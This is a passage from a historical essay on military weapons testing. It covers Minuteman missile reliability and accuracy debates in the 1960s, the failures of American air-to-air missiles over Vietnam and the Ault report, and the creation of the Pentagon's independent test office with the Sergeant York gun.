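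$$\sin\frac{\psi}{2} = \frac{Q}{2-Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{v^2}{gr}$$

with $v$ the speed when the thrust ends, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $r$ the earth's radius. A range of 10,000 kilometres is an angle of 90 degrees and takes about 7.2 kilometres per second. Near that speed, each extra metre per second carries the warhead about 6 kilometres further.

The accelerometer error from the earlier example, 0.001 metres per second squared, makes the computed position wrong by only 16 metres after three minutes. But it also makes the computed velocity wrong by 0.18 metres per second, which moves the point of impact by about 1.1 kilometres. The gyroscopes have to be just as accurate. If their drift shifts the missile's heading by a sixtieth of a degree, the warhead lands one nautical mile to the side after travelling a quarter of the way around the world.

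### Scatter and offset

Engineers usually state a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle that contains half of the impacts. Some centre the circle on the target and others on the average point of impact. A CEP measured around the average point describes only scatter, the variation from one missile to the next. It leaves out the systematic offset, the distance between the average point and the target, which all the missiles share. The V-1 had both kinds of error, since its impacts scattered around a point well away from the target, Tower Bridge.

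An offset can make a missile ineffective even if it has little scatter. A warhead that destroys an underground silo by landing within one CEP of it succeeds half the time if there is no offset. An offset equal to the CEP cuts this to 31%, and an offset of twice the CEP cuts it to 7%. Firing a few more missiles can compensate for scatter, but it helps much less with an offset because they all miss in the same direction.

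Repeated firings at one range reveal both errors for that range. If the impacts are centred half a mile too far east, engineers can correct the guidance until the offset disappears. But the correction may be wrong for a missile that flies a different route.

### What stood in for a real launch

The main substitute was to take missiles out of service and fire them over the Pacific. SAC took a missile from its silo, removed the nuclear warhead, moved the missile to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and had an ordinary missile crew launch it there. On 1 October 1964 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the Deputy Secretary of Defense a secret summary of the results. The analysis forwarded in *MINUTEMAN Missile Reliability* (Wheeler, 1964) covers two unfinished test programmes for the early Minuteman models.

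| Model | Attempts | Launched | Successful in flight | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minuteman A | 26 | 22 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Minuteman B | 23 | 21 | 15 | 0.65 |

Before such results were available, war planners gave a new missile a provisional reliability of 0.2 when it first went on alert, 0.4 when it was ready for operational tests and 0.6 when those tests were nearly complete and supported the increase. The analysis offers two examples as weak evidence for its claim that experience had "proved" this system accurate. The 16 successes in 26 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and planners were still assigning 0.4 to a Minuteman B that was succeeding 65% of the time. Underestimating reliability was at least safer than overestimating it. The analysis also acknowledges that removing the warhead and moving the missile to Vandenberg introduced "some lack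 of operational realism".

SAC launched 51 Minutemen from Vandenberg in 1964 but only 13 in 1974, when it had a force of 1,000. The Joint Chiefs had delegated the job of evaluating the missiles' reliability to SAC, the command that operated them. From 1966 a special SAC agency did this work and reported to the Joint Chiefs.

Nobody came close to testing a full salvo. In February 1966 SAC launched two Minutemen simultaneously from Vandenberg, and its first salvos of two later models also had only two missiles each. Engineers also set off explosives near silos to find out how much shock the silos could take, and exposed missiles to prolonged heat and cold before launching them. In 1970 SAC began exercises at the operational bases that followed every launch procedure except igniting the engine. In a later version of these exercises, in 1974, eleven Minutemen went through simulated launches on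 command.

#### Launches from the prairie

The Air Force tried to launch missiles from operational silos. In November 1964 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara approved Project Long Life, in which crews would fire modified Minutemen with inert upper stages, inert re-entry vehicles and enough propellant for seven seconds of flight. The first test, on 1 March 1965 near Newell, South Dakota, succeeded. Kirtland Air Force Base's *First Minuteman I launch* gives the distance flown as about two miles.

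The next tests were of the newer Minuteman II, near Grand Forks in North Dakota. Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *Project Long Life II* (2012) describes about 150 people gathering on the prairie on 19 October 1966, among them generals, reporters and five farm families whom the Air Force had moved out of their homes. The officers in charge called off the launch when an electronic part failed. On 28 October two crews turned their keys and the first stage didn't ignite. One bystander suggested trying again on April Fool's Day. A third attempt, renamed Giant Boost, failed in August 1968. (The historic site puts it in 1967, but SAC's chronology lists it two days before the first flight of the Minuteman III.)

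The Air Force had a good explanation for the first failure. The faulty part was there to isolate the test missile from the armed missiles nearby, and officers said they could have gone ahead with the launch in a war. This doesn't explain the second failure. If the Minuteman II left its silo as reliably as the Minuteman B did at Vandenberg, two attempts would both fail only about once in 130 times. Something about the test missiles or the silos probably made failure more likely.

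After the last attempt, the Air Force rushed a seven-second missile to Vandenberg and launched it successfully. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, believed that this must have restored public confidence. One success is weak evidence that the modifications weren't to blame and that the problem may have been in the operational silos. In 1972 SAC tested a self-destruct system that would have made full flights from operational silos safer. According to the historic site, the Air Force never launched another ICBM from an operational silo.

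#### Frigate Bird

The United States fired a strategic missile with a live nuclear warhead only once. On 6 May 1962, in a test called Frigate Bird, the submerged submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris A1 in the Pacific. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* records that the warhead flew 1,020 nautical miles and exploded at 11,000 feet with a force of 600 kilotons. FAS's *SSBN-608 Ethan Allen-Class FBM Submarines* describes the shot as very accurate. A 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere made a repeat very unlikely.

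Frigate Bird showed that the submarine, missile, guidance and warhead could work together. It gave almost no information about how often they would, since a single successful shot shows with 95% confidence only that the system works more than 5% of the time. It also couldn't show how the missiles would age. During part of 1963, problems with propellant bonding put the whole Polaris A1 fleet in doubt.

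### The bomber generals and the Secretary

Missile reliability also mattered to the debate over whether to keep bombers. At a House hearing on Air Force procurement in May 1961, Representative George Mahon told officers that Congress might have been "oversold" on missiles, and noted that such doubts supported the case for keeping bombers (*Missile Hearings 16 May 1961*, 1961).

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, made that case in a memorandum of 4 January 1964, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy*. He wanted money for a new bomber. He agreed that the country needed missiles but thought it dangerous to depend mainly on them. Bomber crews had flown more than 80,000 missions in 1963 and made nearly 150,000 scored bomb runs, whereas SAC would fire only a few missiles a year, from special sites unlike the operational ones.

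LeMay was right about the sample sizes, but the bombers' practice runs also left out the hardest part of the mission, so in this respect a bomb run over Kansas was about as realistic as a missile test over the Pacific. No practice run took a crew through Soviet air defences, and according to the same memorandum, the B-52 was losing its ability to get past them.

LeMay's other argument, that a single unexpected fault could disable a whole force, was harder to answer, and he had recent examples. During one period in 1963, trouble with re-entry vehicles made every Minuteman in the first wing unreliable. At the same time, the Atomic Energy Commission considered all the other Minutemen unreliable because of defects in their warheads. Engineers had since corrected these faults, so a defender of the missiles could say that inspection worked, but LeMay could reply that nobody knew which faults it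 had missed.

Senator Barry Goldwater, who was running for president, raised the doubts publicly that month, charging that the missiles were less dependable than officials claimed. McNamara publicly rebuked him. Senator John Stennis announced a review by the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee and warned that much of the information would have to stay secret (*News Release by Senator John Stennis*, 1964). In March, Goldwater told an audience in Detroit that McNamara trusted computers more than generals (Realtime1960s, *Goldwater Hits McNamara in Detroit*).

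The public could check some of this in Time's *The Missile Gap* (1964), which printed the scores from test firings, mostly held under favourable conditions. Atlas, an older liquid-fuelled ICBM, had succeeded in 137 of 199 firings (69%), and Minuteman in 45 of 65 (also 69%), with 11 partial successes. The secret figures that Wheeler supplied in October were a little lower, so Goldwater was right that the missiles often failed, but that was already fairly clear from the published scores.

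McNamara's defenders could reply that the force didn't need every missile to work. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, was certain that American missiles would hit 90% of their targets, because SAC assigned as many as six to a single target. If each works with probability 0.6 and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ missiles works is

$$1-0.4^n$$

or 94% for three missiles and more than 99% for six. This is a strong answer to the low scores. It doesn't answer LeMay's point about shared faults, because six Minutemen with the same defective warhead are no better than one. For that, SAC relied on its mixture of weapons. A fault in the Minuteman would not affect Titan or Polaris missiles, and bombers would follow to attack whatever was left.

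Power was less confident about individual missiles. Time quoted him as saying that nobody had tested the Minuteman "all the way through from stockpile to detonation".

McNamara's reply to the Democratic platform hearings in August 1964 was also about the force as a whole. In Realtime1960s' *Robert McNamara Q&A on National Defense*, he assures his audience that the strategic forces would remain sufficient through the 1970s. He and Goldwater were partly addressing different questions, because a thousand missiles could still deter an attack even if each was unreliable enough to fail four times in ten.

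Test scores didn't determine which missiles McNamara chose either. Between February and May 1964, explosions during fuelling exercises destroyed three Atlas sites, and in May he ordered some of the older missiles retired sooner. The whole Atlas force was out of service within a year. Minuteman's test score was no better, but it needed no fuelling before launch and its crews could fire it much faster.

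### The offset that a test range might hide

Later critics focused on accuracy. Test missiles flew over the Pacific, but missiles aimed at the Soviet Union would fly north, where the earth's gravity differs slightly, and re-enter through different winds and air densities. Engineers might have tuned the guidance so closely to the Pacific range that a consistent error in where the missiles landed would appear only in a war.

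If the gravity model is wrong by 0.0002 metres per second squared, about one part in 50,000, throughout a three-minute burn, the velocity error is 0.036 metres per second. Over a range of 10,000 kilometres, that moves the point of impact by about 220 metres. An error of this size makes no difference to an attack on a city, but it could leave a hardened silo intact.

Missile builders studied what caused a missile's errors as well as where its re-entry vehicle landed. During a test flight, the missile transmitted its guidance readings while ground radars tracked it independently. By comparing the two records, engineers could estimate the separate errors of the accelerometers, gyroscopes and gravity model. This was better evidence than a list of successful shots because they could then calculate what those errors would do on any other route. Satellite orbits also supplied information about gravity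 over the Arctic, where no test missile flew.

SAC also tested along a different route in May 1970, when it sent a Minuteman II to a new target area near Oeno Island in the southeast Pacific. Accurate impacts in two different directions would be evidence against an offset peculiar to one range, but SAC's chronology doesn't give the miss distance for this flight.

The calculation can include only the kinds of error that engineers have thought of. At Newport, the torpedo's depth gear and the recorder used to check it agreed because flowing water distorted both readings in the same way. Missile engineers had more independent instruments than the torpedo engineers at Newport, so a large hidden error was less likely, but test flights over the Pacific could not rule one out for flights over the Arctic.

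How much this matters depends on what the missiles are for. A country that wants to deter an attack needs its enemy to believe that many of its missiles will probably work, but a country planning to destroy the enemy's missiles first needs far more certainty. Even if its missiles are perfectly accurate and have a reliability of 0.6, firing two at each of 1,000 silos would leave 160 silos intact. A shared offset could multiply that number, and the attacker would find out only after starting the war. The critics' doubts therefore weakened plans for a first strike much more than they weakened the case for having missiles at all.

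### MacKenzie and the certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied these arguments in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He interviewed people who had designed and tested the systems and compared their accounts with the documentary record. The book's central question, quoted in *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), is whether there is a "solid foundation of technical fact" beneath the politics.

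MacKenzie found that people disagreed about which tests counted as proof, as well as about the results. People accept a test flight over the Pacific as evidence of how a missile would perform in a war only if they think the two are similar enough. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) applies this idea to later American missile defences, whose supporters and opponents argued over whether the tests resembled an attack.

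The disputes of the 1960s fit this account. LeMay dismissed the Vandenberg firings because the sites were special, while Wheeler's staff regarded them as representative despite some lack of realism. At Grand Forks the Air Force invited the public to watch a more realistic test and, when it failed, argued that the failure didn't reduce confidence in the missile. Had the test succeeded, Brown might well have presented it as proof of reliability. Spinardi borrows the sociologist Harry Collins's term "public experiments" for tests that have to persuade an audience while engineers try to learn from them. The need to persuade makes easy tests attractive, but engineers learn less from them.

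MacKenzie's best-known conclusion is that the people most confident in a weapon tend to be one step away from the technical work, using the weapon or managing the programme. The engineers who produce the measurements know how many assumptions went into them, so they have some doubts. Outsiders committed to a rival weapon or opposed to the programme are the least confident. The pattern is called the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work dips in the middle. MacKenzie drew the curve as a sketch of a pattern he had noticed, without measuring anyone's certainty.

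A member of a university reading group objected to the graph in the post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) because its horizontal axis combines how close someone is to the technical work with which side that person is on. Goldwater doubted missiles partly because he favoured bombers, and being closer to the technical work would not have changed that. The post accuses some critics of missile accuracy of abusing science for political ends. Those critics may have political motives, but they can still be right that nobody has flown a missile along its wartime route.

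Power's case supports the objection about the axis. He commanded the missiles but had not designed them, which should put him at the bottom of the trough, among the people with the fewest doubts. He promised that 90% of targets would be hit, but he also pointed out large gaps in what anyone knew about the Minuteman. He commanded the bombers too, and his doubts about the missile helped the case for keeping them.

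*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) recounts that MacKenzie's book appeared shortly before the "science wars" of the 1990s, in which scientific realists argued with sociologists over whether facts are discovered or socially made. A realist can accept everything MacKenzie reports about the disputes and still make a broader reply, that a missile has a true miss distance whatever anyone believes. This is correct, but it would not have helped a general in 1964, who had no way to measure that distance on the route to Moscow.

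The trough also fails to describe the American torpedo scandal. Newport's engineers produced the measurements and were very sure of them. The submarine captains, one step removed, had the strongest doubts because they had watched their torpedoes fail. Missile crews never fired at an enemy, so they had no such experience to compare with the test reports.

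## Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam, 1965 to 1973

American air-to-air missiles performed far worse in combat over North Vietnam than in pre-war trials, which had suggested that about seven in ten would hit. Between June 1965 and September 1968, Navy and Air Force crews fired almost 600 missiles, and about one attempt in ten destroyed an enemy aircraft, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), better known as the Ault report.

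North Vietnam's air force was small and new. It had no jets of its own until February 1964, when the Soviet Union donated 36 MiG-15s and MiG-17s, according to AFPAAA's *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*. But the MiGs were small and turned tightly, whereas the Americans had developed their missiles to shoot down bombers.

### Radar echoes and hot exhausts

Both services flew the two-seat F-4 Phantom, which usually carried four Sparrows and four Sidewinders. The AIM-7 Sparrow was a semi-active homing missile, so the Phantom had to hold a radar beam on the target while the missile followed the reflection. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015), a study by an Air Force fighter pilot, describes how the crew had to find the target on radar, lock the beam onto it, set several switches, fire, and then keep the beam on the target until the missile arrived. If the radar lost its lock, the missile veered off.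 At low altitude, echoes from the ground could hide the target altogether.

The AIM-9 Sidewinder followed the heat of a jet engine and needed no help after launch, but getting into position to fire it was difficult. The early AIM-9B could detect a MiG only from within a 30-degree cone behind the aircraft. The pilot had to manoeuvre into that cone, wait for a growl in his headset that meant the seeker had found something hot, and fire without turning harder than 2 g, or twice the acceleration of gravity.

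The Air Force had its own missile, the Falcon, which Hughes Aircraft made in radar-guided and heat-seeking versions. The heat-seeking AIM-4D reached the war in 1967 and was badly suited to a dogfight. Its seeker needed cooling, the coolant lasted two minutes, and the pilot couldn't stop the cooling once he had started it. He could start early and risk wasting the missile, or wait and try to remember the switches in the middle of a fight. The Falcon also had to hit its target to explode, whereas the Sparrow and Sidewinder could explode close by. Robin Olds, who commanded a Phantom wing in Thailand, complained that the Falcon would fly through a MiG's exhaust and miss by 12 feet.

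Missiles of this kind steer for a collision instead of chasing the target's tail. If the direction from missile to target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will meet, so the missile turns only when that direction changes. In the usual steering law, its sideways acceleration is

$$a = N V_c \dot{\lambda}$$

where $\dot{\lambda}$ is the rate at which the direction changes, $V_c$ is the closing speed and $N$ is a constant of about 3 to 5. An aircraft flying straight needs only a small correction early on. One that keeps turning needs a growing correction, and with $N$ at 3, even an ideal missile ends up needing three times the target's own acceleration. A MiG in a 5 g turn would therefore require a 15 g missile.

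### Trials against bombers

Both services tested their missiles mostly against high-flying targets that didn't manoeuvre. They expected to fight Soviet bombers, which would arrive without escorts because Soviet fighters lacked the fuel for the trip. The test reports predicted that 71% of Sparrows and 68% of Sidewinders would hit.

The Falcon's early results were much worse. Of 48 fired between January and August 1956, seven intercepted their targets. Inspectors found that 37.5% of the Falcons in one store failed to meet operational standards, and a later check found another 16.5% unfit. The Air Force withdrew the missile for six months in 1957 while Hughes made repairs. An official evaluation in 1956 gave a single Falcon a 25% chance of hitting and a salvo of three a 57.8% chance, which is

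$$1-0.75^3$$

That formula treats the three shots as independent, but all three depended on the same aircraft's radar. The evaluators warned that the radar and its computer might cause trouble.

When the Air Force adopted the Navy's Phantom, it learned very little about how well the aircraft could use its missiles. A squadron in Florida began a limited evaluation in August 1964, nine months after the Air Force version had entered service. It planned 46 Sparrow shots but launched only four missiles in 17 sorties, and it fired no Sidewinders. The scoring equipment failed, so none of the four launches gave a usable result. The evaluators nevertheless called the Phantom's air-to-air capability "somewhat apparent".

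### Counting hits and misses

*Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, gives hit rates for the two services combined. The table uses those rates for the Sparrow in 1965–68 and the Sidewinder in both periods. The other two rows use Fino's figures, which are for kills.

| Missile | Period | Fired | Hits or kills | Success rate |
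|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparrow | 1965–68 | 340 | 27 | 8% |
| Sidewinder | 1965–68 | 187 | 29 | 16% |
| Falcon AIM-4D | 1967–68 | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| Sparrow AIM-7E-2 | 1968–73 | 281 | 34 | 12% |
| Sidewinder | 1972–73 | not given | not given | 19% |

The first three rows add up to 61 successes in 576 firings, which agrees well with the Ault report's one in ten.

The success rate depends partly on what counts as a firing. From 23 April to 11 May 1966, Air Force Phantom crews launched 13 Sparrows and tried to launch three more that never left the aircraft. The missiles shot down one MiG, a success rate of 8% per launch but 6% per attempt. The rate per attempt better measures a pilot's chance of success on pulling the trigger.

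Crews also fired missiles that they didn't expect to hit or didn't need to fire. Before a fight on 23 April, one flight agreed to shoot while approaching the MiGs head-on to identify them, because this might put the enemy on the defensive. Three days later Major Paul Gilmore crippled a MiG-21 with his first Sidewinder, didn't see the pilot eject, and fired two more at the empty aircraft. One of those missed, which lowered the Sidewinder's hit rate even though the fight was already over.

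The combat records were poor. The Pentagon's Red Baron project, which studied air combat over Vietnam, found that the official "box scores" disagreed, partly because their compilers defined an encounter differently. Fighters had no recording instruments, so the researchers interviewed the crews. *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 1967) lists 248 encounters up to March 1967 and warns that many sightings are probably missing.

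None of this comes close to explaining the gap, because 27 hits would be 71% only if about 300 of the 340 Sparrow firings were left out.

### What the trials had left out

Many crews fired at low altitude at small aircraft that were turning hard. The Phantom's computer calculated when to shoot by assuming that the target was a bomber flying straight at high altitude, so it was little help in these fights. Pilots had to judge by eye whether a MiG was within the missile's envelope, the distances, angles and speeds at which the missile could hit. Major Robert Dilger called the AIM-9B "totally hopeless" in a dogfight, though he thought it reliable within its limits. He used it mainly to scare MiG pilots or to attack those who hadn't seen him.

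Minimum range was another problem. The fuze stayed unarmed for roughly the first 3,000 feet so that the missile would not explode beside the aircraft that had fired it. The rules of engagement often forced crews to get nearly that close, because they had to identify a target before firing and, without a reliable electronic method, usually had to see it. On 10 July 1965 Phantom crews detected two MiGs at 33 miles, but were too close to use their Sparrows by the time they recognised them.

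The time available was very short. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 500 knots each and the American crew recognises the MiG at two nautical miles, which is about 12,150 feet. They will reach the minimum range in

$$\frac{12{,}150-3{,}000}{1{,}690} \approx 5.4 \text{ seconds}$$

The Ault report puts the Sparrow's preparation time at 5.2 seconds, made up of 3.8 seconds for the radar and missile to get ready and 1.4 seconds between pulling the trigger and launch. A crew that had locked on early needed only 1.4 seconds, but in a turning fight it often had to lock on again.

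General William Momyer, who commanded the air war from Saigon, wrote afterwards that the identification rule had prevented many kills. He was probably right, but dropping it would have led to American deaths. In a fight near Hanoi in May 1967, Captain James Craig mistook silver-winged aircraft below him for MiGs and was already turning to attack when he realised they were American F-105 bombers. Most Phantom pilots disliked the rule but preferred it to shooting down friendly aircraft.

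Storage and handling also did damage that a test range wouldn't show. Unlike a bomb, which left the ship only once, a Sparrow might hang under a fighter for dozens of flights and carrier landings before anyone fired it. Carriers lacked suitable equipment for loading it, and many missile parts arrived unusable because they were poorly packed. "Missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs," the Ault report observes. A faulty guidance unit went back to the United States and did not return to the fleet in the western Pacific for about nine months. Heat and humidity also turned the sealant in the Phantoms' electrical connectors into gum. Each aircraft had about 600 of these connectors, and replacing them took 2,000 hours of work.

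The simpler Sidewinder coped better with rough handling. At a demonstration in 1955, Hughes kept its Falcons in an air-conditioned room, while the Navy's engineers stored their Sidewinders on a mattress in a pickup truck. Ground crews could test the Sidewinder's seeker before a flight by shining a flashlight at it.

Some failures remained unexplained. A team of Air Force and company specialists who went to Southeast Asia in 1966 found that four Sparrows launched in ideal conditions had missed. They concluded that the missile was unlikely to achieve a kill even if properly maintained.

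### A fighter without a gun

Before the results came in, the services had already made other decisions based on the results they expected. After Sparrow tests in 1955, Navy engineers became convinced that missiles were better than guns for intercepting bombers, and by 1957 they had removed the cannon from the Phantom's design. The Air Force stopped developing guns for fighters the same year. Few pilots noticed that the missiles' minimum range was about the same as a cannon's maximum effective range, which meant that a fighter without a gun had no weapon it could use at close range.

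In the 1950s Frederick Blesse, who had shot down ten aircraft in Korea, told Momyer that fighters would still need a gun when they got too close for missiles. Momyer replied that no enemy would survive long enough to get that close. Blesse objected that this was true only if the missile worked. By Blesse's account, Momyer answered, "All the missiles work." In the early 1960s Momyer told another officer that the Phantom would get a gun "over my dead body". He was then in charge of deciding what equipment the Air Force needed.

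Confidence in missiles also made close combat seem hardly worth practising. After two training accidents, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command restricted how hard Phantom crews could manoeuvre. Many senior officers accepted such limits because they thought intercepting a bomber would mean climbing to its height, choosing a missile and pulling the trigger. New Phantom pilots had six months to learn everything from landing to bombing, which left little time for dogfighting.

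North Vietnamese pilots discovered that they were fairly safe just in front of a Phantom. A Red Baron analysis of 29 fights found that the Phantoms could have used a cannon in 23 of them. In spring 1967 Blesse, by then a senior officer at Da Nang in South Vietnam, had his wing's Phantoms carry a gun in a pod under the fuselage. The Air Force had tested the pod mainly for attacking ground targets, and it was heavy and awkward to aim at aircraft. Crews still shot down ten MiGs with it, plus one shared with an F-105. The F-4E, which had a built-in gun, reached the war in late 1968, and its crews shot down five MiGs with that gun.

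Adding a gun earlier might not have helped every crew. Captain Kenneth Holcombe, who had shot down one of the first MiGs with Sidewinders, warned that a gun would tempt Phantom crews into slow, turning fights that the MiGs were likely to win. The risk was real, but gunfire accounted for 40 of the Air Force's 137 victories in the war, many of them by F-105s, even though planners had thought guns obsolete.

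### The missile's life from factory to firing

In July 1968 the Navy's senior officer ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why combat results remained so poor. Earlier reviews had each covered one part of the problem, such as training or production, and kept making the same recommendations. Ault's five teams examined the missile at every stage from manufacture to repair, asking whether industry built it well, whether depots delivered it in good condition, whether ships and squadrons launched it ready to work, whether crews understood it, and whether repairs restored it. They visited factories, carriers and weapon stations. In August more than 200 people met at Point Mugu, California, and listed slightly over 200 problems.

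Ault's teams calculated the Sparrow's overall success rate by multiplying the success rates of successive stages, a rule Lusser had worked out for the V-1. They compared results from tests of new missiles, practice firings by fleet squadrons in the United States, and combat.

| Stage | New missiles | Fleet practice | Combat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft's radar and missile guidance work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
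| Missile fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew makes no disabling error | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole chain | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Even new Sparrow missiles fired by testers succeeded less often than the promised 71%. When ordinary squadrons fired them in practice, the success rate was less than half what testers had achieved, even without an enemy interfering. Radar and guidance problems caused most of that drop. The rate fell further in combat, mainly because of crew errors, but also because more missiles failed to fire. Ault's teams attributed these misfires mainly to the way the Phantom launched the Sparrow, which was designed to slide off a rail but was instead pushed out from under the fuselage.

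Ault had hoped to find a few major faults that the Navy could fix at once, but he found a "virtual jungle of problems". Contracts set goals for quality when they should have set requirements. Squadrons had gone to sea with aircraft that had never fired a missile. There were nine forms for reporting a malfunction. When experienced pilots flew mock combat on an instrumented range, they took about half of their simulated shots outside the missile's envelope.

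The recommendations would cost about $62.5 million to start and $20 million a year after that. They included firing a missile from every fighter at least once a year, repairing Sparrows in the Philippines, and freezing designs so that engineers could concentrate on reliability. Ault also wanted to delay the next Sparrow, the AIM-7F, until it worked properly, and to buy more of the AIM-7E-2, a "dogfight" version with half the minimum range. Recommendation 11 of the 15 on aircrew training was to set up an advanced fighter school at Miramar, California, which opened in 1969 and became famous as Topgun.

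Topgun partly corrected crews' misplaced trust in their missiles. The Navy had taught them to expect a missile to hit whatever they fired it at, and many fired when it had no chance of hitting. A pilot who has practised against small, agile aircraft can recognise a bad shot and wait for a better one, so he relies on the missile less often and with better reason.

### Training or equipment

The Air Force, by contrast, saw its losses to MiG-21s as mainly a technical problem and invested in better missiles and aircraft. One missile, the AIM-4D Falcon, performed so badly that commanders in the Pacific decided within three months to return to the Sidewinder. The Air Force then developed its own improved Sidewinder, the AIM-9E, although the Navy already had a better one.

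The case for training usually rests on the number of MiGs shot down for each American aircraft lost to them. In most accounts, the Navy's ratio rose from between two and three before 1969 to about twelve in 1972 and 1973, while the Air Force's stayed at around two. But the Navy's later figure comes from only about two dozen victories, which at twelve to one implies two losses. Two more losses would have halved the ratio. The services also flew over different parts of North Vietnam, so they didn't meet the same opposition.

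The Sparrow provides a better comparison because both services used the AIM-7E-2. Fino reports that each had a success rate of about 12% with it, so the Navy's better training evidently didn't make the Sparrow work. The Navy's advantage must have come from something else, and its Sidewinder, the AIM-9D, is an obvious candidate. The AIM-9D could follow a turning target better than the Air Force's AIM-9B, and its coolant lasted almost four hours. During Ault's inquiry, the Navy fired 12 Sparrows in combat without a kill and shot down two MiGs, both with AIM-9Ds.

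Ault's own figures also suggest that better equipment would have helped the Sparrow more than better training. Crews who never made an error would have raised its success rate from 13% to 19% with the equipment as it was in combat. Equipment as good as new would have raised it to 39%, even with the crews' usual errors. This comparison slightly understates the value of training, since firing from a better position also makes the missile more likely to hit. But the equipment caused some of the crews' errors, because the Phantom's displays made pilots look down into the cockpit during a fight and didn't reliably show when a target was in range.

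Training probably mattered more for getting a chance to shoot and for not being shot down. In their first 18 months of combat, Air Force Phantoms destroyed 14 MiGs for four losses even though their Sparrows hardly ever hit anything, so the exchange ratio depends on much more than the missile. Crews who were shot down rarely saw the attacker, and few had practised against an aircraft like a MiG, according to *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, a summary in the Air Force magazine Torch. Randy Cunningham, who shot down five MiGs for the Navy, had flown more than 200 practice dogfights before he went to war, while an Air Force pilot he met, who had just come from flying transports, had flown 12.

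The Navy's record before Topgun also offers some evidence that training mattered. During the 1965–68 campaign, pilots of its older F-8 fighter, who practised dogfighting regularly, had the best results per engagement among American pilots. But the F-8 also had four cannons, and its only missiles were Sidewinders, so its pilots had more suitable weapons as well as better practice.

By the Gulf War of 1991, the Sparrow's hit rate had risen to 51% and the Sidewinder's to 67%, according to CSBA. This improvement can't settle the argument, because the missiles were newer versions, training had changed over nearly two decades, and the crews faced a different enemy. It does show that guided air-to-air missiles were a sound idea, and that Momyer had relied on them about 25 years too early.

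## The independent test office and the Sergeant York gun

In July 1970, while the Navy was still dealing with the failures of its missiles over Vietnam, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, appointed by President Nixon, reported on the Pentagon's management. The panel, led by the insurance executive Gilbert Fitzhugh, made 113 recommendations, according to Time. Its staff also studied weapon testing and proposed a test office independent of the services. Congress created one 13 years later, and an Army anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York was among the first weapons the office judged.

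### Testing the contract and testing the weapon

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) warned of a growing tendency in the Pentagon to accept good results from functional tests, which check a weapon against its contract, as proof that it was ready for war. It called a system that functions perfectly but can't cope with the current threat "worse than useless".

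The staff found that testing worked best when a service's testers reported directly to its chief and were independent of both the developer and the user. This arrangement met considerable resistance within the services. The staff also wanted a civilian-led test group under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, with its own budget, because a service's spending on tests often competes with its spending on new equipment.

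The panel printed the study without endorsing it. The staff thought that unless the Pentagon radically changed how it acquired weapons, operational tests would probably come too late to decide whether a major weapon should go into production. But they rejected the common belief that useful testing had to wait for production models. They wanted evaluation to start with the first statement of requirements, using analysis and tests of components.

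By the early 1980s each service had an operational test agency separate from its developers. But the agency still belonged to the service, and a service that has spent years asking Congress for a weapon usually wants it to pass. GAO later found, in 1985, that the data sheets Congress received had omitted or misrepresented some operational test results. Asman (1983) complained in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the Pentagon was rushing weapons into production without realistic tests. Two months later, in September 1983, Congress passed the law that set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

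The President appoints the director from civilian life, and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, the Pentagon may not decide on full production of a major weapon until the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" means that ordinary troops can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable" means that they can keep it working in the field. The director has no veto, so a Secretary can go ahead after a bad report, but Congress will also have the report.

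The statute originally required the director to report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally". Congress removed that sentence in 1993, according to the amendment notes in CustomsMobile's reproduction of the law. The director is still the Secretary's principal adviser on operational testing. For major programmes, the director also decides how many weapons the service must buy for the tests, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, so a programme office can't save money by testing only a few.

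### A gun made of proven parts

The Army began the Sergeant York programme in February 1977, originally calling it DIVAD, for "division air defense". It wanted a gun that could travel with its tanks and protect them from helicopters and attack aircraft in any weather. The weapon had twin 40 mm guns on an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's. The radar found and tracked aircraft, and a computer ranked them by threat, predicted their paths and aimed the guns. A crew of three supervised the system and fired the guns.

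The prediction was difficult because a shell takes seconds to arrive. If a pilot starts a 3 g turn as the gun fires and the shell needs three seconds to reach him, he will be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 9.8 \times 3^2 \approx 130 \text{ metres}$$

from where the computer expected. The shells had a proximity fuze, but it worked only within a few feet of the target. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the programme, admitted that no computer could handle a target that kept dodging. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account, argues that a human gunner would do better because he can see which way an aircraft is about to turn. Perhaps he can, but his shells take just as long to arrive.

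Hovering helicopters were difficult for a different reason. The radar picked out moving objects by the change in frequency of their echoes,

$$\Delta f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$
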